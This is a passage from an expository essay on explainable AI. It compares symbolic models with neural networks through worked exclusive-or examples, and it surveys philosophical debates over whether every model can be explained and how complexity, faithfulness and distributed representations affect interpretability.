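# Whether every machine learning model can be explained, and why symbolic models are easier to explain than connectionist ones

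## What symbolic and connectionist models are, and what it means to explain one

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a patient's medical record or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk of stroke or the label "cat". A programmer picks a family of possible functions, and a training procedure searches that family for one whose outputs closely match the examples. The resulting function can be accurate even if its users have no idea why it gives the answers it does. Researchers in explainable AI work on this problem. They commonly believe that every model can be explained in some way, and that models written in symbols are easier to explain than neural networks.

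The belief that symbolic models are easier to explain appears in a table in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), which rates explainability as "difficult" for statistical machine learning and "possible" for programs learned in logic. Cropper and Dumančić call the comparison simplified, and they base the rating on logic being close enough to natural language for people to read easily. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already complained that researchers ranked models by interpretability without defining the word. He found a similar claim, that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, true on some meanings of the word and doubtful on others, so the terms need to be defined before the models can be compared.

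### Models written in symbols

A symbolic model consists of discrete symbols with stated meanings and explicit rules for combining them. The simplest kind is the rule list, a series of rules of the form "if p, predict q" in a fixed order, followed by a default. The first rule whose condition holds for an input determines the output. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Its first rule predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, its second for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and its third for anyone with more than three. The only other part of the model is the default, which predicts no for everybody else.

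A search program called CORELS found that list. It builds lists from a set of candidate conditions and scores them on the training examples. Whenever it can prove that no extension of a partial list will beat the best list so far, it discards the partial list and all its extensions. It finishes with the best-scoring list and a proof that no other list in the search space scores better. On data from Broward County, Florida, the resulting lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending.

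A decision tree arranges the same sort of tests in branches. The answer to one test determines which test comes next, and each path ends in an output. Angelino and colleagues note that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list, so the two differ mostly in layout.

Logic programs can express more, because their rules contain variables and relations. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice builds lego for a living and enjoys it; Bob builds it without enjoying it; Claire enjoys it but is an estate agent; Dave is an estate agent who doesn't enjoy it. From these facts a learner can produce the rule that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys it is happy. In another example, the learner starts with three words, each paired with its last letter, and definitions of a list's head (its first item)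 and tail (the rest). It returns two rules. If a list's tail is empty, its head is the last item; otherwise, the list's last item is the last item of its tail. These rules work on words of any length, even though the three training words were short.

This kind of learning is called inductive logic programming, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies it to legal decisions. Cropper and Dumančić remark that many researchers are surprised to hear it called machine learning, though it passes the usual test of improving with more examples. Specialists wrote the rules of the best-known expert systems of the 1970s by hand, but a model with learned rules is also symbolic, because the term describes a model's form, however the model was made.

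### Networks of weighted units

A connectionist model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes input units that carry features of the case at hand, output units that carry the result, and hidden units in between. Each unit that receives signals multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice is relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Nearly all the units do the same calculation, so networks with the same layout differ almost entirely in their weights.

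The usual way to find the weights is backpropagation. The weights start as random numbers. For each example, the procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the difference, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, write the result as y = f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. They explain that the middle layers are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what the earlier layers should do. Since no one assigns a hidden unit its role, it has no label when training ends.

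Given the example of the four people and their lego, a network learner would therefore return a table of numbers, whereas the logic learner returned a sentence. Connectionists hold that such numbers store information non-symbolically, often with each item spread over many units. Many models, such as linear regression, are neither symbolic nor connectionist.

### One function written three ways

Exclusive-or is the smallest function that shows the difference well. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and returns 1 when exactly one of them is on. A model that only adds up its weighted inputs cannot compute it, because turning x2 on has to raise the output when x1 is off and lower it when x1 is on, and a single fixed weight can't do both. Goodfellow et al. show that the best such model outputs 0.5 in all four cases.

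As a decision tree, exclusive-or reads: if x1, answer not-x2; otherwise answer x2. The textbook's network has two hidden units and computes

y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1).

Another network, also with two hidden units, computes

y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1).

Call them the counting network and the difference network. The table runs all four inputs through each model.

| x1 | x2 | Tree | Counting network | Difference network |
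|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x1 is off, so answer x2: 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | x1 is off, so answer x2: 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 is on, so answer not-x2: 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | x1 is on, so answer not-x2: 0 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row, but their hidden units compute different things. In the counting network, one hidden unit holds the number of inputs that are on, and the other becomes active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on. In the difference network, one hidden unit becomes active when only x1 is on, and the other when only x2 is on. The output is 1 if either unit is active.

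We found those descriptions by feeding in each input and watching what each unit did, since the formulas don't contain them. The tree didn't need this step because its parts already had names. A function can have more than one symbolic form, and an equally good tree starts with x2 instead, but anyone can tell which of the two trees they have by reading it.

The networks also disagree on some inputs, although they agree on the four in the table. When x1 and x2 are both 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

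Both networks are also unusually tidy. The textbook's network is a connectionist model written by hand, whereas the reoffending list is a symbolic model made by a machine. According to the textbook, training would usually not find whole-number weights that are so easy to read. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network on exclusive-or and found 85 different parts of it that each computed the function perfectly alone. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

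### Properties of explanations

An explanation of a model is an account of why it gives the outputs it does. Philosophers dispute whether an account that nobody can understand still counts as one. A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a rule list that illustrates both global and local explanation. Other researchers had learned the list from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to estimate the chance of a stroke within a year. The first of its seven lines gives patients over 60 with hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body, a 58.9% chance. Of the remaining patients, those with a cerebrovascular disorder get 47.8%, then those who have had a transient ischaemic attack, a kind of brief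 stroke, get 23.8%, and so on down to a default of 8.7%. The whole list is its own global explanation. A local explanation for one patient might be that the estimate is 23.8% because the patient has had a transient ischaemic attack and neither of the first two lines applies. The part about the first two lines is easy to leave out, but the explanation is incomplete without it. A full local explanation for a patient who gets the default has to include all six conditions that failed, so even a very readable model gives longer reasons for some outputs than for others.

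An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does or computes, whether or not it sounds plausible. The nearest term in Murdoch and colleagues is descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world. In one of their cases, researchers fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that fewer of them died, and the data recorded the deaths that followed treatment. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of that model but a poor guide to treatment. The researchers caught the error because they could read the model.

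Lipton describes the reverse failure. In one project, a program learned to choose actions in a game, and a separate model learned to produce verbal explanations by imitating what human players had said about their own play. Those explanations could sound sensible without describing how the program chose its actions.

"Matches what the model does or computes" covers two standards, a weaker one about the model's outputs and a stronger one about its internal computation. The exclusive-or networks show the difference. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" is faithful to what both networks do on the four inputs. "One unit detects that both inputs are on, and its signal cancels the count" is faithful to the computation inside the counting network but not to the one inside the difference network. The weaker standard may be enough for someone checking a model's decisions. Someone who wants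 to predict what a model will do on untried inputs has more reason to want the stronger one, as the result at 0.5 suggests.

Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a model's output for a given input by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person can reasonably inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output, and it caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them within that limit. Murdoch and colleagues go further and require that the intended reader can run the whole decision process mentally and reason about it. Size matters a great deal under either definition, and Lipton observes that this can mean the size of the whole model or the work needed to compute one output. A full binary tree twenty levels deep has over a million end points, but any single input passes only twenty tests, so a person could easily follow one decision without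 ever taking in the whole tree.

Lipton concludes that no model family is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. That seems right for simulatability, since anyone who can add can simulate both exclusive-or networks, but probably nobody can simulate the million-leaf tree as a whole.

The exclusive-or tree's advantage is another property, which Lipton calls decomposability. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning, such as a branch labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Symbolic form helps with this but doesn't guarantee it. A tree that splits on "feature 17 above 0.3" has explicit rules, but a doctor can't interpret them without knowing what feature 17 is.

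### Explanations built in and explanations made afterwards

A person can read some explanations directly off the model, as with the stroke list. Others, called post hoc, come from a separate method applied after training. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, is one of several that *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes. It approximates the model around a single input with a much simpler linear model, and presents the simple model's weights as the reasons for the output. A saliency map instead measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

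Restricting a model to a readable form can lower its accuracy on complicated data, as Murdoch and colleagues note. A post hoc method leaves the model unchanged, but there is usually some doubt about whether its explanation is faithful to the model, since LIME's linear model is only an approximation and a saliency map holds only near the input in question.

The two exclusive-or networks show how narrow that can be. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0, both output 0.9. If x2 is raised slightly, the counting network's output rises and the difference network's output falls by the same amount. A method based on small changes would report opposite effects for x2, each faithful to its own network. Testing only the four whole-number inputs would not reveal this difference.

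Both symbolic and connectionist models can have built-in explanations or need post hoc ones. A person can read the difference network directly once told what to look for, while the million-leaf tree would need a post hoc summary as much as most networks do.

### Two questions in one

Garouani and colleagues follow earlier work in holding that a good explanation must be understandable to people and must accurately depict the model's behaviour. An explanation can meet one requirement without meeting the other, so asking whether a model can be explained means asking both whether a faithful explanation exists and whether a person can obtain it and follow it.

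For the exclusive-or networks, the answer to both questions is yes. For a network with billions of weights, a complete record of the weights and the arithmetic would reproduce every output exactly, but no one could read it. If that record counts as an explanation, then one exists, but the second question remains open. Its answer also depends on the reader. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a genomics model. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician might each want a different account of it, all consistent with one another.

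Philosophical arguments about what an explanation is bear mainly on whether every model has one. Theorems bear both on that question and on how easy a model is to explain, because a proof can show that an explanation of a given kind always exists, or set a limit on how quickly a computer could find it or how short it could be. Experiments test whether people can follow an explanation by measuring how well participants work with trees, rules or other models. Case reports on expert systems describe what happened when people had to use and maintain large sets of rules over years. How easy a network is to explain depends first on whether an explanation can be obtained at all. The evidence on this comes from arguments about how weights store information, laboratory studies of what units in trained networks respond to, and attempts to translate whole networks into rules, formulas or programs.

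## Philosophical arguments that every model has an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, in the same sense as magnets, tumours or anything else that scientists study. They were responding to the worry that the most accurate medical AI systems may deserve the least trust. The most accurate networks tend to be complicated, many researchers assume that complicated networks are less explainable, and doctors may be unable to judge a system they can't explain. Erasmus and colleagues think this reasoning confuses explaining a network with understanding it. They first argue that complexity never stops something from being an explanation, then sketch several explanations of one large network.

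### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have debated what counts as an explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues use four accounts from that debate instead of inventing a new one for AI.

| Account | What an explanation consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law | Magnets attract ferrous metals, and there is a magnet near a steel bearing, so the bearing moves |
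| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law and particular facts that together make the event probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the chance of breast cancer, and a patient with breast cancer has the mutation |
| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that lead to the event | Two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel out |
| New mechanist | The entities and activities that regularly produce the event, with no gaps | Ribosomes, messenger RNA and other molecules bind and move until the cell releases a new protein |

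Erasmus and colleagues then defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that a phenomenon stays explainable however complex its explanation becomes. The deductive account gives the clearest case. Suppose that a statement x follows from a law L and some facts E. If we replace L with several more detailed laws, L1 to Ln, that together entail L, then x still follows from those laws and E. An explanation of the moving bearing that included friction, the distance to the magnet and the laws of motion would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws.

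The argument for the other accounts is similar. Extra statistical facts may raise or lower the probability of the event, but the inference is still inductive. Extra causes or parts make a mechanism more complicated, but it is still a mechanism.

Erasmus and colleagues distinguish between changes that destroy an explanation and changes that add complexity to it. For example, we can explain why some salt dissolved in water by citing the law that all salt dissolves in water. Adding that a magician had put a spell on the salt makes the explanation worse, because the spell is irrelevant, but the conclusion still follows. Replacing the law with "only salt under a spell dissolves" destroys the explanation, because the new premise is false.

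The thesis protects an explanation that already exists. It doesn't provide one for a neural network, so the argument also needs an example.

### Explaining a network that reads mammograms

The example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four grades and 87% when choosing between dense and non-dense. In a later trial in the clinic, the figures were 90% and 94%. The network uses a standard design called ResNet-18, with 17 layers that scan for patterns in the image and a final layer that combines the results. It has more than 11 million weights.

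A deductive explanation of one grade has as its premises all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network returns the most probable grade. The grade follows from these by arithmetic. The deduction has the same form as the short calculations for the exclusive-or networks, but with millions more premises.

Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical account differently, to explain the network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and data. For the causal-mechanical account, they cite the signals that pass between units. For the new mechanist account, they describe the units and layers, what each does, and how the process starts and ends. They could also describe the electronic circuits, but they see no need to unless something about the grading depends on the hardware.

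The deductive method would work for any model that a computer runs, as long as the facts include any random draws. This is the best support for the claim that every model has an explanation. The method works for both rule lists and neural networks, although the deduction for a rule list is shorter. Any advantage for symbolic models therefore has to come from what people can do with the deduction.

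### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think complexity interferes with understanding. In their view, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and standing in the right relation to that explanation. Philosophers disagree about what the relation is. For Henk de Regt, it involves seeing roughly what a theory implies without doing exact calculations, while Michael Strevens describes a psychological state of grasping. On either view it depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist can't follow. A person can therefore explain something without understanding it.

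Philosophers who favour pragmatic accounts, such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, object that an explanation has to suit an audience. On this view, a list of 11 million weights explains nothing because it doesn't answer anyone's question. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purposes without building the audience into the definition of explanation. They add that if understanding requires an explanation, a lack of understanding does not prove that there is no explanation.

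This reply shows that their position is consistent, but I doubt it would persuade a pragmatist, who can accept every fact about the network and still use "explanation" more strictly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement about neural networks to people expecting different types of explanation.

The claim that understanding requires an explanation can also be disputed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) draws on work by Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz about "objectual" understanding, a grasp of how the items in some domain are connected. A person can have some understanding of this kind without an actual explanation. For instance, a radiologist might learn which grades the network tends to give to which kinds of image, and so understand something about the network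 without knowing why it works that way.

### An account on which complexity does matter

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) accepts the thesis for all four accounts but argues that it fails on a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. On this account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. For example, Newton's laws can be used to derive the paths of planets and projectiles as well as the tides. A set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and puts stricter limits on what can fill each pattern's blanks.

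The mammogram network does well only on strictness, because only pixel values can fill the blanks in its first layer. It covers one narrow task, and its premises include every weight. Prasetya concludes that it gives no unifying explanation unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede in their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, that adding a description of a network can make a body of theory less unified, but they insist that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. They also argue that unification is a property of whole theories, so one should look for it in the science of neural networks. For example, researchers use gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, to analyse many different networks, and the ResNet-18 design can sort images into more than a thousand categories.

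The reply works only if a very small amount of unification is enough. Prasetya admits that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thinks the mammogram network clearly fails wherever the threshold is set. Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

Kitcher's criteria also do not separate symbolic models from connectionist ones. The short rule list for predicting reoffending needs few premises, but its task is as narrow as the mammogram network's. The logic program for finding a word's last letter does better, because its two rules cover words of any length.

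### Whether the deduction is a scientific explanation at all

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the thesis even for the original four accounts, calling it "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produces the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues mean explanations that researchers can write down, so they have to answer the charge that the thesis is false.

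One of Páez's objections is that the deduction contains no laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general, but the weights are particular facts about one device. A defender could count the weights among the particular facts and use the rules for computing each unit's activation as the general premises. The conclusion would still follow, but these premises would be mathematical, and Hempel had laws of nature in mind.

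Páez also argues that nobody can check whether the description is true, because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and there is no direct access to the hidden layers. The two exclusive-or networks show why this argument is weak. Someone who can't tell which network they have from its outputs on the four training inputs can still find out by opening the file and reading the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can change its activations at any point. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network's internal parts do.) Páez's objection does hold for people who use a company's model but can't see inside it.

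Páez's objection to the inductive-statistical account seems right to me. If a reliable program for recognising cats recognises a cat, its reliability gives us reason to expect that result but doesn't explain how the program reached it. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem only by explaining the accuracy of the whole model, whereas Hempel's account was meant for single events.

Páez objects to the two causal accounts because a network's signals are numbers, so talk of causes inside it is only an analogy. The hardware contains real causes, but different runs can use different physical components. By contrast, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for mechanisms, because studying a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. Whether Páez's objection succeeds depends largely on what counts as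 a cause. On James Woodward's account, a cause is, roughly, something that would change the outcome if someone changed it, and a unit's activation can meet that condition. Páez himself suggests that an account like Woodward's would suit networks better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

Networks are also hard to explain for a reason that has little to do with size. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as structurally transparent, since anyone with the file can inspect every part, but points out that the features they learn are hard to interpret. Even the exclusive-or networks, which have two hidden units each, needed labels for those units. The indefeasibility thesis is about complexity, so it doesn't help with missing labels. A separate dispute, associated with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, is about whether a network's internal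 states have the kind of structure that symbols have.

Páez would drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he judges by what people can do. Someone who understands a model can say how its output would change if the input were different, repair the model, or exploit it. Experimenters can test these abilities, but the existence of a deduction does not show whether anyone has them.

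### Whether explanation can keep up with size

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares an explanation to a compressed file that has lost some of the original detail. Explanations can't keep growing with models, because too much information overwhelms people. For any given form of explanation, explaining a larger model therefore requires more compression and loses more detail.

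Sarkar doesn't think a full record of weights and activations would solve this. Physicists know the equations that govern three bodies attracting one another, but they have no general formula for the resulting motion. They can model the flow of a fluid without tracking its molecules. By analogy, knowing the weights may not be enough to explain a model in some cases and may be unnecessary in others.

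The training data might help to explain why a model turned out as it did, but there is too much of it for people to examine. Sarkar calculates that fifty people checking the 14 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, would need nearly 300 days at eight hours a day. A thousand people would need almost four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

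He concludes that explanation may never catch up, but that this matters less than it seems. Many uses of AI are low-stakes, and people explain their own behaviour without describing their neurons. For example, an employee who arrives late can usually explain it well enough by saying that the bus didn't come.

The bus example also weakens the argument about size, because the detail an explanation leaves out matters only if the question depends on it. The number of weights is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. For example, one sentence can describe all four outputs of the exclusive-or network that Méloux and colleagues trained, even though the network has many redundant parts. Sarkar's worry is more serious for models whose behaviour is complicated, and theorems set limits on how short some faithful explanations can be.

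### Partial, local and approximate explanations

Erasmus and colleagues define "interpretation" as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways, and these classifications clarify the issues better than asking only whether a model can be explained.

An interpretation is partial if it changes the premises or the reasoning but still explains the same statement. One example is a shorter proof of the same result from the same premises. A total interpretation changes everything, including the statement being explained. Suppose an explanation shows why a variable v is relevant to the grade, and someone discovers that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing v with "white tissue" throughout gives a new explanation of a new statement, that white tissue is relevant to the grade.

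The difference between local and global explanations is relative. One explanation is local compared with another if it explains only a subset of the outputs that the other explains. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. The simpler rule f(x) = x explains every output exactly for positive inputs, but it is wrong for negative ones.

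An interpretation may also be approximate or exact. If a network computes f(x), an approximate interpretation offers a simpler function g(x) with similar outputs. One measure of the mismatch is the squared difference summed over all inputs, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx. An exact interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues call isomorphic, expresses the same function in a different form.

Páez, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that a simpler stand-in for a model must be partly false, because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. That seems too strong, because the exclusive-or tree matches the counting network on all four inputs without being the same model. The tree's account of the outputs is exact, though it leaves out what the hidden units do.

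Decision trees can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, so in principle every ordinary neural network has a global interpretation as a tree. Erasmus and colleagues report that, in practice, trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning a tree makes it easier to read but less accurate. A person can understand a sentence in English without understanding its equivalent in another language, and similarly, even a perfect translation of a network into symbols produces understanding only if the reader can follow the result.

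### A spectrum from look-up tables to theories

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) also treat explainability as a matter of degree. They use "interpretability" for how well someone can understand a model's structure, and "explainability" for how well someone can connect that structure to existing scientific knowledge. They hold that machine learning models differ from traditional physical models only in size, so the same scales apply to both.

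Newton's law of gravitation scores highly on both scales. A physicist can tell from its form alone that it allows closed orbits, whatever the strength of gravity. Astronomers' simple formulas for the density of dark matter around galaxies are easy to interpret, but nobody can explain why they have the form they do. Deep networks rank as barely interpretable, and simple models such as shallow decision trees rank much higher. Gambhir and colleagues warn that the ranking is subjective.

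Their scale of explainability runs from a look-up table of the training data to a hypothetical theory of everything. The table gives the right output for every input it contains and none for any other input, and the only explanation for an output is that the table has that entry. This is a problem for anyone who equates explainability with symbolic form, because a look-up table is about as explicit as a model can be. The table also meets the deductive standard, since each stored output follows from the table and the input. That standard therefore counts both the table and Newton's law as explainable, despite the large difference between them.

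On this view, more explainable models are less flexible. A model tied closely to known principles can fit fewer kinds of data than a look-up table, which can fit anything.

### Choosing between rival explanations

A scale for models doesn't help us choose between different explanations of the same model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a real case in which two research teams studied the same mathematical task and gave explanations that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

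Several of the virtues have mathematical definitions. Let E be an explanation, x_T the observations available when someone devised it, and x_I the observations that came later.

- Accuracy is P(x_T | E), the probability that E gives to the original observations.
- Fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability that it gives to the later ones.
- Simplicity can mean the number of things E mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may disagree.
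- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k(E) is a measure of its complexity.
- Co-explanation is log P(x_T | E) minus the sum of log P(x | E) over the separate observations x. It measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must make testable predictions and give an unbroken causal account. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing among valid explanations. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and the search for general laws. They therefore treat unification as a mark of an explanation's quality, which is roughly the role Erasmus and Brunet wanted it to have.

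The counting network illustrates the virtues. Suppose one person describes it correctly, and another wrongly gives it the mechanism of the difference network. Both explanations predict all four original outputs, so they are equally accurate on those cases, but the wrong one fails when both inputs are 0.5. The second person could add an exception for that case, but the explanation would fail again when both inputs are 0.6, where the network returns 0.8, and each new exception would make it longer.

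We can identify the wrong explanation without any new inputs by looking inside the network. When only x2 is on, the hidden units of the counting network hold 1 and 0, but the wrong explanation predicts 0 and 1. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call faithfulness to a model's outputs behavioural faithfulness, and the stronger standard, which they apply layer by layer, explanatory faithfulness.

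They also argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system will want more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly in the right direction.

### Whether people could understand every network

All these standards assume that people can grasp the concepts a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle holds that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle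 and leave its exact formulation to future work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

Philosophers can work out by argument what follows from a definition of explanation. If a deduction from the weights is enough, every model has an explanation. If an explanation must also unify many phenomena or satisfy an audience, some models may have none. But we can't work out from a definition whether a particular network uses concepts that people could learn, or whether anyone could find a usable explanation of it in a reasonable time. The answers depend on what the network has learned, how hard it is to search for an explanation and who will read it.

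## Arguments from how the two kinds of model represent what they know

Anyone with a neural network's file can follow the arithmetic that leads to an output about a patient or a borrower, but that arithmetic is done on weights and activations. A rule-based program reaches its output through statements about the patient or borrower. Cognitive scientists argued over this difference in the late 1980s, mainly because they wanted to know which kind of model the human mind resembles. At least one computer scientist has since used their arguments to claim that nobody can explain a deep network.

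### What the form of a rule gives its reader

Suppose a bank decides on loans with three rules:

1. If an applicant's yearly income is at least three times the yearly repayments, the applicant can afford the loan.
2. If an applicant has missed no payments in the past two years, the applicant is reliable.
3. If an applicant can afford the loan and is reliable, approve the loan.

The program refuses every loan that these rules don't approve. Dana earns £30,000, would repay £8,000 a year and has missed no payments, so she gets her loan.

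The parts of these rules have fixed meanings. "Reliable" stands for the same condition in rule 2, which defines it, and in rule 3, which uses it, whoever the applicant is, so a reader has to look it up only once.

The rules are also compositional, in that the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The condition in rule 3 holds exactly when both of its halves hold. If the bank replaced "and" with "or", a reader could work out the new policy before the program made any decisions under it.

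A person can read or change one rule without touching the others, a property known as modularity. If the bank changes "two years" to "five years" in rule 2, the other two rules stay the same. It's also easy to predict that the change will hurt applicants who can afford the loan and last missed a payment between two and five years ago. Modularity comes in degrees, though. If someone adds a fourth rule that counts anyone with a guarantor as reliable, rule 2 alone no longer determines who is reliable, and that prediction fails for applicants with guarantors. This interaction is easy to spot among four rules but much harder to spot among the thousands in a large expert system.

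Finally, each step of a run is a statement. Dana's income is above 3 × £8,000 = £24,000, so she can afford the loan. She has missed no payments, so she is reliable. Therefore, the program approves the loan. Someone who disagrees with the decision can point to the step they dispute.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives a social reason for expressing knowledge in rules, although he was defending connectionism. Many people can access such knowledge, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it, and even a novice can apply it. Nations write laws and organisations write procedures as rules for the same reasons. But Smolensky thinks that these requirements apply to knowledge people share, and that an expert's intuition doesn't have to meet them. For example, an experienced loan officer may be unable to state what makes an application look wrong.

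### Concepts as patterns of activity

Smolensky proposed that intuition works like a network in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. This is called a distributed representation. One of his examples is a model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. There, the word "go" was a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician could explain that feature, but it isn't a concept people use when they say "went".

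He attributed this to a trade-off. A symbolic program performs complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. A connectionist unit can do only simple arithmetic, so a network that does anything complicated needs units with more complicated meanings.

His subsymbolic hypothesis is the part of his account most relevant to explanation. It holds that a complete, formal and precise description of the intuitive part of the mind exists only at the level of units, so any description in terms of ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Suppose the bank trained a network of this kind on its past decisions. The description "It approves people with good incomes and clean records" might fit most of the network's outputs, but the exact conditions for approval could be stated only in numbers.

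If the hypothesis is true of a model, nobody can give an explanation of it that is both exact and in the reader's own terms. The deduction from the weights that Erasmus and colleagues describe is exact, but it contains no concept of a clean record. The hypothesis still allows an imprecise explanation in concepts, and doesn't settle whether that explanation would be wrong about one applicant in three or one in a million. Smolensky offered it as a hypothesis about human minds, to state what connectionists were testing, and he thought a substantial empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away.

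### Whether a complex state has meaningful parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn published a critique of connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in the same year. They grant that both camps assign meanings to internal states. In their view, the camps disagree about whether a state with a complex meaning has parts that carry parts of that meaning, as the sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary". They call such parts constituents.

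They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one has the form "P and Q", it writes P. The same operation works for any P and Q, however long, because it depends only on the form of the expression. The connectionist machine has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node has no part that means A. Swapping all the labels would not change how the machine runs.

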